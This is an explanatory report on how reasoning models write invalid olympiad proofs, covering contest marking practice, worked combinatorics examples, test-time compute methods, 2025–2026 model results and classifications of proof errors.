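# Invalid olympiad proofs by reasoning models, and whether more test-time compute prevents them

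## What counts as a correct olympiad proof, and what is test-time compute?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it gives its answer. Researchers often test these models on problems from mathematical olympiads, contests in which school students write proofs. The models' scores have changed quickly, but a proof can still fail in the same ways. It can have the layout and vocabulary of mathematics and reach a true conclusion, yet contain a step that does not follow. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Whether more test-time compute prevents invalid proofs depends partly on what markers accept as a proof and partly on what the extra computation does.

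### The contest and its marks

The best-known olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in Romania in 1959 and now draws teams from more than 110 countries. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems without a calculator. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections. Each of the six problems is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Only a complete and correct argument earns full marks, though partial progress can earn some credit. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) require each mark to be a whole number. Team leaders and the host country's markers, called coordinators, read every script separately against a marking scheme fixed before the contest, then meet to agree on the score.

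Evan Chen has been an IMO coordinator and ran the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a proof contest with published marking schemes. In *Contest Rules FAQs*, he gives the usual meanings of scores out of 7: 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a tiny slip, 5 for a small gap that isn't central to the argument, 2 for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for some real progress, and 0 for busy work and special cases. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare because markers first decide whether a script has all the main ideas. If it does, they deduct from 7; otherwise, they add points from 0. Strictness varies by country, and Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, describes the IMO as more generous with partial credit than American contests.

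People who grade models have borrowed this scale, sometimes in a coarser form. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, used four main grades: 7 for correct, 6 for almost correct, 1 for partial and 0 for incorrect. Human experts could also give any whole number in between. They graded proofs because a correct final answer can come from flawed reasoning, and because guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

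### Wrong answers, unsound proofs and incomplete ones

An argument is sound if every step it needs follows from the problem's assumptions, earlier steps or known results. If any needed step does not follow, the argument is unsound, even if its conclusion is true. Checking for soundness is therefore stricter than checking only the conclusion, since a sound argument's conclusion is always true.

Wrong answers are the easiest failures to spot. In one problem from UKMT's *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1 2025 Markers’ report* (2025), frogs sit on the first *n* of 1000 lily pads arranged in a circle. A frog may swim four pads in either direction to a free pad. It may also jump three pads to a free one if frogs occupy both pads in between, and those two frogs then leave the game. Candidates had to find every *n* for which a single frog can remain. The three smallest values are 1, 3 and 9,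 and some candidates concluded that the answer was the powers of 3. The correct answer is every number of the form 8*k* + 1 or 8*k* + 3, which includes 11.

An invalid proof takes longer to catch when its answer is right. Another problem on the same paper cuts an 11 × 11 grid into ten L-shapes and one single square, where each L is the top row and left column of what remained. The task is to count the ways to put the pieces back together, with rotations allowed, so that the single square ends up in the third row and third column. A valid proof starts by placing the pieces from largest to smallest. The largest L fits only in a corner of the grid, which leaves a smaller square, and the same reasoning applies to each L after it. Each L therefore lies on the left or the right, and independently at the top or the bottom. The single square lands in the right place exactly when two of the ten Ls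 lie on the left and two lie at the top. There are 45 ways to choose each pair, so the answer is 45 × 45 = 2025.

Many candidates did the same multiplication but assumed that the pieces nest, with the smaller ones always filling a square inside the next. This is true on this board, but it needs proof. UKMT shows why with an infinite version of the problem, in which one L-shape of every size can tile the whole plane without nesting. Many scripts that reached 2025 got less than half marks because they didn't prove that the pieces nest.

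An incomplete proof can consist entirely of valid steps. Suppose a contestant shows how the frogs in the frog problem can get down to one when *n* is 8*k* + 1 or 8*k* + 3, and admits to not having ruled out other values. Everything in the script is true and justified, so the marker gives credit for that half, even though it doesn't prove the full statement. If the contestant added "clearly no other value works", they would be claiming the full result without having justified a step it needs. Chen tells contestants that phrases such as "it's easy to see" make a grader wonder whether the writer understands the step or is bluffing.

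Markers have to decide how serious a gap is. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes this as the slow part of the job, since a messy or non-standard proof with something missing needs a ruling that applies equally to everybody. The final answer often counts for little. In one sample scheme from Chen, for a problem that asks for all integers with a certain property, the correct list alone earns 0 of 7 points, while an otherwise correct solution with a wrong list usually loses only 1.

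### Tools for counting and for extremes

Four devices from combinatorics are common in olympiad proofs. One is a bijection, which pairs each element of one set with exactly one element of another, with none left over in either set. The two sets therefore have the same size, so a solver can count a difficult set by counting an easier one. The L-shape solution uses a bijection, though not the term, when it matches each arrangement of the pieces with exactly one pair of left–right and top–bottom sequences.

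Double counting means counting one set in two ways and equating the results. Take all pairs made of a subset of {1,...,*n*} and an element of that subset. Each of the *n* elements belongs to 2^(*n*−1) subsets, which gives *n* · 2^(*n*−1) pairs. Sorting the pairs by the size *k* of the subset gives the same total in another form:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\binom{n}{k} = n\,2^{n-1}.$$

The identity holds only because both counts cover the same pairs, each exactly once.

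An invariant is a quantity that no permitted move can change. In the frog problem, swimming does not change the number of frogs and jumping removes two, so an even number of frogs stays even and can never become 1. This proves that every even *n* fails. It does not prove that every odd *n* succeeds, and 5 and 7 also fail. An invariant can show that something is impossible, but showing that something is possible takes a separate argument.

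An extremal proof establishes the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity, and it has two parts. The bound shows that no case can do better than a certain value, and the witness is a concrete object (a colouring, tiling, graph or strategy) that reaches it. A proof of a maximum needs both, because the true maximum might be lower than the bound if there is no witness, and another object might beat the witness if there is no bound.

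Chen (2025), in *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad*, gives a good example of an olympiad problem. Each cell of a 45 × 45 grid holds a black or white mouse. A move swaps the two colours in a 2 × 2 block that has black mice at top left and bottom right and white mice in the other two cells. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves over all starting arrangements.

For the bound, label the columns from −22 to 22, left to right, and the rows from −22 to 22, bottom to top. Give each position a weight equal to its row label times its column label, and let the energy of an arrangement be the total weight of the positions with black mice. In a block with row labels *a* and *a* + 1 and column labels *b* and *b* + 1, a move changes the energy by

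$$ab+(a+1)(b+1)-a(b+1)-(a+1)b = 1.$$

The energy cannot start below −½(22 · 23)² or finish above ½(22 · 23)², so there are at most (22 · 23)² = 256,036 moves. The proof then needs a starting arrangement from which the moves take the energy from its lowest value to its highest.

This last part is easy to get wrong, even on a 3 × 3 board, where the same reasoning gives a bound of (1 · 2)² = 4 moves. With B and W for the colours and the rows listed from the top, the arrangement BWW, BWW, WBB gets stuck after two moves however one plays, although it has the lowest possible energy and looks like a natural candidate. Changing one mouse, to give BBW, BWW, WBB, makes four moves possible. The USEMO markers gave no credit for a construction made of solid blocks like these. Their scheme gave 1 point for the answer, 1 for a working construction and 4 for the bound, while a complete solution earned all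 7.

### One bijection, checked in full

The set {1,...,*n*}, for positive *n*, has as many subsets of even size as of odd size. To prove this, let *f*(*S*) be the set obtained from a subset *S* by adding 1 if it is missing and removing it if it is present. When *n* = 3, *f* pairs the empty set with {1}, {1,2} with {2}, {1,3} with {3}, and {2,3} with {1,2,3}.

This is a complete proof only after a few checks. First, *f*(*S*) is always a subset of {1,...,*n*} because 1 belongs to that set. Second, adding or removing one element changes the size by exactly 1, so *f* sends even-sized subsets to odd-sized ones and vice versa. Third, applying *f* twice restores the original subset. Two different even-sized subsets therefore cannot have the same partner, since applying *f* again would have to give both. Every odd-sized subset *T* also has an even-sized partner, because *f*(*T*) has even size and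 *f* sends it back to *T*. There are 2^*n* subsets in all, so there are 2^(*n*−1) of each kind.

Pairing each subset with its complement, the set of elements it leaves out, shows why the check on sizes matters. This map is also its own inverse, so it is a bijection from the collection of all subsets to itself. However, it matches even-sized subsets with odd-sized ones only when *n* is odd. It works for *n* = 3, but for *n* = 2 it pairs the empty set with {1,2}, and both have even size.

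The claim is false for *n* = 0. The empty set's only subset is itself, which has size 0, so there is one even-sized subset and no odd-sized one. The proof fails at the first check because there is no element 1 to add. The exercise in *Bijective proof* excludes this case by specifying a positive integer *n*. People sometimes forget that condition. In a mailing-list exchange with Propp (2014), Dan Asimov stated the result for "any finite set", which includes the empty set, and described the standard proof as picking an element and then adding or removing it.

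Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that accepts a proof only if it can check every step mechanically, does not allow that kind of oversight. In mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, the theorem is that the number of even-sized subsets minus the number of odd-sized ones is 1 for the empty set and 0 for every other finite set. The *Formalization Blueprint for “An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics” by Darij Grinberg* has separate lemmas for the facts that adding or removing a chosen element twice restores the original subset, and that doing it once changes the subset's size from even to odd or from odd to even.

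### Where the extra computation goes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Training determines how the model computes these probabilities, and therefore much of how the finished proof reads. A reasoning model first generates a chain of intermediate work, where it may try small cases or abandon an approach, and then writes the solution. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and removed the chain before human judges saw the solutions, so a check that appeared only in the chain earned no marks.

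The most direct way to use more test-time compute is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, since each additional token requires another pass through the network. The model can use the extra tokens to test a claim for *n* = 0 or reread a doubtful step, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

One can also sample several solutions to the same problem, which can differ because the sampling is random. Best-of-*n* generates *n* solutions and returns the one that a selector ranks highest. The runs can take place in parallel, and together they use roughly *n* times the compute of one. Selecting by the true marks gives an upper limit on what any real selector could achieve with those solutions. Petrov and colleagues also ran each model four times on each problem, but they did so to make their averages more reliable, not to keep the best attempt.

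A real selector has to judge proofs without knowing their marks, often by using a model again. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a proof or a witness is correct. A model verifier reads the proof much as a marker would, and it can accept an incorrect proof (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). The model that wrote the proof can also use the verifier's objections to revise it. A generate-verify-refine loop repeats the checking and revision until a version passes the verifier or the budget runs out.

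The remaining option is to run something other than a language model. A program can check all 512 arrangements of the 3 × 3 mouse board to confirm that the maximum is four moves, or replay a proposed sequence of moves and reject an illegal one. The 45 × 45 board still needs a general argument. Lean can check one, but a person or a model must first write the statement and the proof in Lean, and the statement has to match the problem. The subset claim, for example, would have no valid Lean proof if it were stated for every *n* including zero.

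## How well do reasoning models write olympiad proofs now?

In early 2025 most reasoning models could barely write an olympiad proof. By July 2026 some had perfect scores at the IMO. Over that period, the graders changed from former olympiad contestants to panels of models, and the rules on how many attempts counted changed too. A month before that IMO, one of the best models scored only 65% on an all-combinatorics test.

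### The 2025 contests

Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Two graders marked each solution, from a group of four who had all competed for a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Seven of the models averaged below 5%. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks, an attempt at Problem 1 by xAI's Grok 3.

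The team added stronger models after the first round of grading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%, and a May update of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6, or 30%. Nearly all of their points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. The DeepSeek update came out after the problems were public, so its training data could have included them.

At the IMO that July, publicly available models scored below 40%. Experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, and each scored 35 points, just enough for a gold medal. Both worked within the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* attributes their results to general-purpose training and extra test-time compute, with no contest-specific training.

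Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that IMO coordinators had graded and certified Google's result. OpenAI instead relied on former medallists to grade its result.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the unsolved one was much harder than any they had solved before. The same systems might have earned a perfect score if that problem had been slightly easier.

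### The tiling problem that nobody's model solved

The remaining problem, Problem 6, is about a 2025 × 2025 grid. Matilda places non-overlapping rectangular tiles, possibly of different sizes, with their sides on the grid lines, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

An obvious arrangement leaves a diagonal uncovered. The squares on each side of it form a staircase, and 2024 tiles cover each staircase, for 4048 in total. This arrangement can't use fewer, because a tile containing two of the squares immediately to the right of the diagonal would also have to cover a diagonal square, and the same is true on the other side. This argument is valid, but it gives a bound for only this arrangement, so a solver who assumes that the diagonal is best gets the wrong answer.

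A 4 × 4 grid is large enough to show this. With the diagonal uncovered, it needs six tiles. Now leave uncovered the second square of the first row, the fourth of the second, the first of the third and the third of the last. One 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four dominoes around it cover everything else, so five tiles are enough. When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum for an *n* × *n* grid is

$$n+2\sqrt{n}-3,$$

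which is 5 for *n* = 4 and 2112 for *n* = 2025.

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reference proof of the bound that uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. Listing the column of the uncovered square in each row gives the numbers from 1 to *n* in some order. Let *a* and *b* be the lengths of the longest increasing and longest decreasing sequences that can be formed by deleting numbers from this list. The theorem guarantees that *ab* ≥ *n*, so for *n* = 2025, *a* + *b* is at least 90, which is the 2√*n* term in the formula. The rest of the proof has to connect these lengths to the number of tiles, and a full solution also needs a tiling that uses exactly 2112 tiles.

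DeepSeekMath-V2, another system with a gold-level result on the 2025 exam, also failed this problem but solved the other five. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the problem to ten newer models, with four attempts each, and none solved it.

### Near-perfect and perfect scores in 2026

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the group behind the MathArena testing platform, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. It lost 3 of 168 points over four attempts at each of the six problems. GPT-5.4 averaged 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model, 60.7%.

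A jury of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked each solution. If their scores were close, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, each judge received the others' evaluations and marked again. People then reviewed every solution. They reviewed the two geometry problems less thoroughly because many solutions contained pages of algebra. For these problems, they assumed that the jury had together found every error, and they focused on marking those errors consistently.

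Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored 42 out of 42 on the July 2026 IMO, in marking that Anthropic organised itself. The gold-medal cutoff was 29. The model wrote four solutions to each problem without tools, at its highest thinking setting and with up to 256,000 tokens of output. One solution came from a rerun with less thinking, after the original attempt ran out of tokens. Three models, two of them Anthropic's, checked the solutions against a rubric, and all three judged all 24 correct. Human experts marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

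Only models checked the other 18 solutions, so they may have wrongly accepted a few. Still, four apparently correct attempts at every problem are better evidence of reliability than one correct attempt at each.

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes an outside test of eight models on the same problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol got 42. Claude Fable 5 got 41, losing a point on Problem 3. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got 35, and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30. These totals are upper limits because Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem.

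Huawei also announced a perfect score for its model Celia, as did Xiaohongshu for dots-note-3.0. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver had already solved all 12 problems of Putnam 2025, a university contest, with proofs checked in Lean.

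### A hundred combinatorics problems

ComBench's 100 problems come from 15 competitions held between 2000 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and national team selection tests. Zhang and colleagues left out problems whose main difficulty lay outside combinatorics. All 100 problems require a proof, and half also require a separate witness in a fixed format. A program written for each of these problems checks the witness.

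The benchmark gives each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 marks out of 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the marks using a marking scheme for the problem and a reference solution where there was one. If the witness fails the program's check, a 7 drops to 6 and a 6 drops to 1, while lower marks stay the same. One of GPT-5.5's proofs relied on a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" without specifying it. The model also did not supply a valid witness, so its mark fell from 6 to 1.

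Each of the ten models made four attempts at every problem. GPT-5.5 had the best average, 65.4%. MathArena had tested four of the same models on the 2026 USAMO:

| Model | ComBench, proof only | ComBench, proof and witness | ComBench overall | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4% | 68.4% | 65.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1% | 64.5% | 60.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
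| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.8% | 52.6% | 45.2% | 60.7% |

The other six models averaged between 16.8% and 24.9% on ComBench. One of them, SU-01, lost many marks because it didn't follow the required output format. GPT-5.5 had no formatting failures, so it lost marks only on the mathematics.

### How 98% and 65% can both be right

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of problems. An olympiad paper mixes subjects, so a model can do very well overall while being unreliable at one of them. In an extreme case, Google DeepMind's systems solved neither of the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO but all four of the others (Google DeepMind, 2024). A model that got 65.4% in combinatorics and full marks in every other subject would average about 88% on a paper with the 2024 mix, and about 94% on a paper with only one combinatorics problem. The paper wouldn't have to be unusually easy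 for that average to reach 98%.

GPT-5.5 did far worse on ComBench than on the 2026 USAMO, even though the age of the problems should have favored ComBench. Most of ComBench had been public for years, so models may have seen solutions in training, whereas the USAMO problems were new.

A score on a six-problem test also depends heavily on which problems are chosen. Each is worth nearly 17% of the total, so one hard problem can turn a perfect score into 83%, as Problem 6 did in 2025. Running a model four times doesn't help, because every run uses the same problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that contests this small can track the field's progress but cannot reliably compare models. The table supports this. GPT-5.5 scored 33 points lower on ComBench than on the USAMO, while Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher. If combinatorics were harder by a fixed amount, all four models' scores would have dropped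 by about the same amount.

ComBench's coarser marking scale would change little in GPT-5.5's USAMO result, because almost all of its solutions earned 7 and would do so on either scale. Even if all three lost points came from one solution that scored 4, and ComBench's scale cut that score to 1, the average would fall only to 96.4%. The scale could have a larger effect on ComBench itself, where half-finished proofs are more common and a solution that might otherwise earn 3 or 4 has to get either 1 or 6. The penalty for failed witnesses has a small effect by comparison, lowering GPT-5.5's average on the construction half from 72.3% to 68.4%, or about two points over the whole benchmark.

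The model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tends to mark generously, so harsh marking is probably not the explanation. When it marked the 2026 USAMO solutions alone, it gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 66.1%, compared with 47.0% after human review, and gave itself 85.7%, compared with 74.4%. Its average for GPT-5.4 matched the reviewers' 95.2%. On ComBench, Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of its marks by hand, accepting 45, considering four debatable and rejecting one. Only five of the 50 marks were for GPT-5.5, which is too few to say much about how the judge marks that model, but nothing here suggests that harsh marking accounts for the third of the points it lost.

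The sampling settings are harder to assess. MathArena used each developer's recommended settings and the most tokens the developer's service allowed, and ran GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning level. ComBench set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.6 for every model and gave each model a separate token limit. Choices like these can change a score a lot. On a set of programming problems, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50% when MathArena let it call tools 200 times instead of 20. ComBench's settings may have lowered GPT-5.5's score, and a rerun at MathArena's settings would be needed to measure by how much.

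### The models that have come since

The four leading models on ComBench all now have successors. ARC Prize's *Results*, a leaderboard for abstract puzzles, lists versions of Gemini 4 released in October and November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash released in October, and GPT-6.2 released in November. Kimi K3 had replaced K2.6 by the time of Cline's IMO test. That test also included GLM 5.2, the successor to another of the ten models.

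Some newer models had already overtaken the ComBench leaders on other mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores of 88% for Claude Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5 on the hardest part of that benchmark. On research questions from June 2026, Anthropic reports 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 66.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These newer models would probably also beat 65.4% on ComBench, but it is difficult to predict by how much, because both of the other tests are graded only on the final answer.

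## What kinds of error do invalid proofs contain?

About three-fifths of the failed proofs on ComBench either lacked the main idea of a solution or tried to prove the wrong conclusion. Another quarter went wrong at a particular step, for example by relying on a false lemma (a smaller result that the main proof uses). Several teams had already classified the errors of older models in 2025, but most of their categories describe faulty steps rather than missing ideas.

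### How researchers classified errors in 2025

When Petrov and colleagues tested models on the 2025 USAMO, their graders noted the first error or inadequate explanation in each solution. They sorted these failures into four classes. Logic errors, which include fallacies and unjustified leaps, were the most common. Claude 3.7, for instance, derived a fact about one coefficient of a polynomial, then treated it as true of all of them. Assumption errors introduce a false or unproved claim, as when o3-mini assumed without proof that a certain point lay outside a circle.

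The graders used the label "creativity" for solutions whose whole strategy was wrong, such as o3-mini's argument that Bob wins a game in which Alice has a winning strategy. The last class was algebra and arithmetic errors. DeepSeek-R1, for example, ruled out a correct value after calculating a sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016. But most models were good at calculation, and the May update of DeepSeek-R1 made no serious errors of this kind.

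*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) used many more problems. It took 455 from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, from which each year's IMO problems are chosen. Seven evaluators read solutions by five models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each evaluator had won a national-level olympiad medal or had completed or was pursuing a relevant PhD. Only 3.8% of the best model's solutions were fully correct.

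The evaluators chose from six error labels and could apply more than one to a solution. "Inventing wrong facts" was the most common label for four of the five models. "Proposal without verification", which means proposing a method without arguing that it works, was the second most common overall. The other four were proof by example, circular reasoning, calculation mistakes, and trial and error (finding answers by guesswork without ruling out others).

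One of the invented facts appears in a proof about *n* blocks, each weighing at least 1, with a total weight of 2*n*. The task is to prove that for every *r* from 0 to 2*n* − 2, some of the blocks together weigh between *r* and *r* + 2. The model claimed that any two different totals must differ by at least 1. Blocks weighing 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5 disprove this, because the first two differ by 0.5. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't help, because the proof needs consecutive totals to be close together and a minimum distance between them doesn't guarantee that.

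Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, had a model do the classifying. They gave ten models 200 proof problems from school and undergraduate mathematics, about 11% of them from competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each proof and picked any that applied from ten error types. Four types dominated for every model:

- **Logic violation:** a step breaks a rule of logic or algebra. From *a* < *b* and *c* < *d*, for example, it does not follow that *a* − *c* < *b* − *d*, since 1 < 2 and 0 < 5 but 1 is greater than −3.
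- **Hidden assumption:** the proof uses a theorem or operation without establishing its conditions, such as differentiating a function known only to be continuous.
- **Vague argument:** the proof relies on intuition, a picture or the word "obvious".
- **Incomplete proof:** an essential part is missing, such as one direction of an "if and only if" statement.

The last of these shares is probably too high. The judge sometimes called a proof incomplete because it used an unfamiliar theorem, even when the proof applied the theorem correctly. People also marked 240 of the answers to check the judge, but they compared only its verdicts on whether each proof was correct, not the error types.

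The three classifications have a lot in common, although the matches are approximate:

| What went wrong | Petrov and colleagues | Mahdavi and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An important claim has no argument | Logic | Proposal without verification | Vague argument |
| The proof uses a false or unproved fact | Assumption | Inventing wrong facts | Hidden assumption |
| A few cases stand in for all cases | Logic | Proof by example | Over-generalization |
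| The proof assumes its own conclusion | Logic | Begging the question | Circular reasoning |
| A calculation is wrong | Algebra/arithmetic | Calculation mistakes | Logic violation |
| The whole approach is wrong | Creativity | No direct match | No direct match |

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen judges marked the proofs as correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification for each mark. The paper uses these evaluations to describe common mistakes qualitatively. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who marked them independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error. Since even experienced judges miss errors, counts of particular kinds of error will be rough.

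### Proof by example

A proof by example checks a few cases and concludes that the statement holds in general. Mahdavi and colleagues give an example from a problem about a labyrinth made of *n* infinite straight walls, no two parallel and no three meeting at a point. Merlin paints one side of each wall red and the other blue. Wherever two walls cross, a door connects the two opposite corners where a red side meets a blue one. The task is to find how many knights Morgana can always place so that no two can ever meet, however Merlin paints the walls.

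The model worked out that the answer was 2 for one wall, 3 for two and 4 for three, and concluded that it was always *n* + 1 for *n* walls. The formula is correct, but checking three cases doesn't prove it.

Counting regions and doors gives a valid proof. The walls divide the plane into 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 regions, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 doors. Each door reduces the number of groups of connected regions by at most one, so at least *n* + 1 groups remain, and Morgana can put a knight in each.

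The proof must also show that Merlin can hold her to that number. Suppose the plane is turned so that no wall is horizontal, and Merlin paints the left side of every wall red. Every door then connects the region just above a crossing to the region just below it. A loop of doors would need a region with two doors leading down, but no region has more than one lowest corner, so there are no loops. Each door therefore reduces the number of groups by exactly one, which leaves *n* + 1. The model's solution contains neither half of this argument.

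Proof by example was more common in problems that ask for a final answer, where a model can often guess the answer from a pattern in small cases. DeepSeek-R1 got 63.2% of the final answers right, but none of those solutions was fully correct. The best model on this measure, o3-mini, gave correct proofs for 14.3% of its correct answers. The later models in the Open Proof Corpus did much better, though on easier contests. When o3 had the right answer, its proof was valid 59.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did even better.

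Some models still generalized from small cases in 2026. On the 2025 × 2025 tiling problem, Qwen3.6-35B, one of the smaller models on ComBench, answered 4048. It claimed that the minimum number of tiles for an *n* × *n* grid is 2*n* − 2 for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and used this to support the same formula for *n* = 2025. The formula is already wrong for *n* = 4, where it gives six tiles but the minimum is five.

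### The 2,945 failures on ComBench

Of the 4,000 proofs on ComBench, 2,945 earned less than full credit or received no mark. Zhang and colleagues used the model judge's critiques to assign each failure one main reason.

| Main reason | Proofs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing core mechanism | 1,213 | 41.2% | The proof makes local observations about a process but never finds the invariant that controls it |
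| Wrong mathematical target | 588 | 20.0% | The proof argues for an incorrect final value, such as 4048 tiles |
| Format or unscored | 324 | 11.0% | Part of the solution is missing or the marking software cannot read it |
| False lemma | 290 | 9.8% | The proof claims, wrongly, that every maximal arrangement is balanced |
| Faulty induction | 202 | 6.9% | Removing an object leaves a smaller case that no longer meets the conditions |
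| Unjustified leap | 144 | 4.9% | The proof asserts that a greedy choice can always be extended |
| Incomplete case analysis | 114 | 3.9% | The proof covers functions that are always positive, always zero or always negative, but not those that change sign |
| Other mathematical error | 70 | 2.4% | An unusual counting or notation error |

The core mechanism is the central idea of a solution, such as an invariant, a bijection or a way of building the required object. A proof with the wrong target may prove a different statement or optimise the wrong quantity. The example of incomplete cases comes from Guo and colleagues, who call this error "wrong division".

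Some invalid proofs use induction incorrectly. An induction proves a statement for every size by deriving each case from smaller ones, which must also meet the statement's conditions. For example, it is true that if everyone in a group has at least two friends in it, some of them form a ring in which each person is friends with the next. A careless proof removes one person and applies this statement to the rest. But someone who remains may now have only one friend in the group, so the statement doesn't apply to the smaller group.

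Formatting failures have little to do with mathematics, and one model, SU-01, produced 187 of the 324. If all formatting failures are excluded, missing mechanisms account for 46% of the remaining failures and wrong targets for 22%.

These figures don't show that missing ideas have become more common since 2025. Neither Mahdavi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues had a category for missing ideas, so they had to label such solutions by what they contained instead, such as an invented fact or a vague argument. The studies also classify unfinished proofs differently. Incomplete proofs were one of the four main types for Guo and colleagues. ComBench has a category for proofs that make real progress but never finish, for example by proving a bound without giving a matching construction, but includes it in "other" because it accounted for less than 2% of failures.

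Giving each proof one main reason for failing also hides overlaps. The 4048-tile solution has the wrong final value and no valid argument for a lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues mention both faults in explaining its score of 0. It could reasonably count as either a wrong target or a missing mechanism. Their hand check of 50 marks covered the scores and the judge's reasoning, but not the choice of error category. Differences of a few percentage points between categories may therefore reflect how the critiques were worded or sorted.

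### What changes in stronger models

GPT-5.5 had the fewest failures on ComBench, and Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, had the most. Each model wrote 400 proofs. In the table below, "broken step" combines false lemmas, faulty inductions, unjustified leaps and incomplete cases.

| Model | All failures | Missing mechanism | Wrong target | Broken step | False lemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
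| GPT-5.5 | 174 | 85 | 32 | 54 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 120 | 29 | 47 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 245 | 108 | 44 | 85 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 271 | 107 | 42 | 106 | 37 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 349 | 122 | 106 | 112 | 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 363 | 180 | 75 | 65 | 19 |

Missing mechanisms make up about half of the failures of both GPT-5.5 and Gemma. False lemmas make up 13% of GPT-5.5's failures and 5% of Gemma's, although the counts were similar, at 23 in 400 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 19 for Gemma. GPT-5.5's share is larger mainly because it had far fewer failures of other kinds. It had 117 missing mechanisms and wrong targets combined, compared with Gemma's 255. Broken steps differed less, with 54 for GPT-5.5 and 65 for Gemma.

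One possible explanation is that a model has to find an approach before it can make a mistake in carrying it out. GPT-5.5 may have got further on some problems where Gemma had no useful idea, then failed at a later step. The published counts can't confirm this because they don't show how both models did on each problem.

False lemmas account for 18% of Kimi K2.6's failures, 15% of Nemotron's and 8% of Gemini's, so they do not become steadily more common as models improve. Individual models also have their own weaknesses, such as faulty inductions, which make up 15% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures compared with 4% of Gemini's.

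If we exclude formatting failures, wrong targets make up 17% of the failures of the four best models and 25% of those of the other six. Broken steps make up 33% and 26%, respectively, and missing mechanisms make up close to half in both groups. Even these grouped comparisons rest on fewer independent cases than the number of failures, because a model may repeat an error when it tries the same problem again. For example, GPT-5.5's 23 false lemmas could come from as few as six problems.

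In 2025, however, Guo and colleagues found that the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the strongest models in their test, had a noticeably lower proportion of logic violations and vague arguments than the others. Most of the test problems were not from olympiads, and the judge was itself a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

### Missing ideas and broken steps

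A proof that has the right idea and one broken step may need a different remedy from a proof with no workable idea. In the first case, a verifier can identify the faulty step, and the model may be able to repair it without changing the rest. GPT-5.5's solution with the unspecified "zig-zag deletion pattern" is close to the first case. It proved the lower bound and explained what the construction had to achieve, but it didn't specify the pattern or prove that it works.

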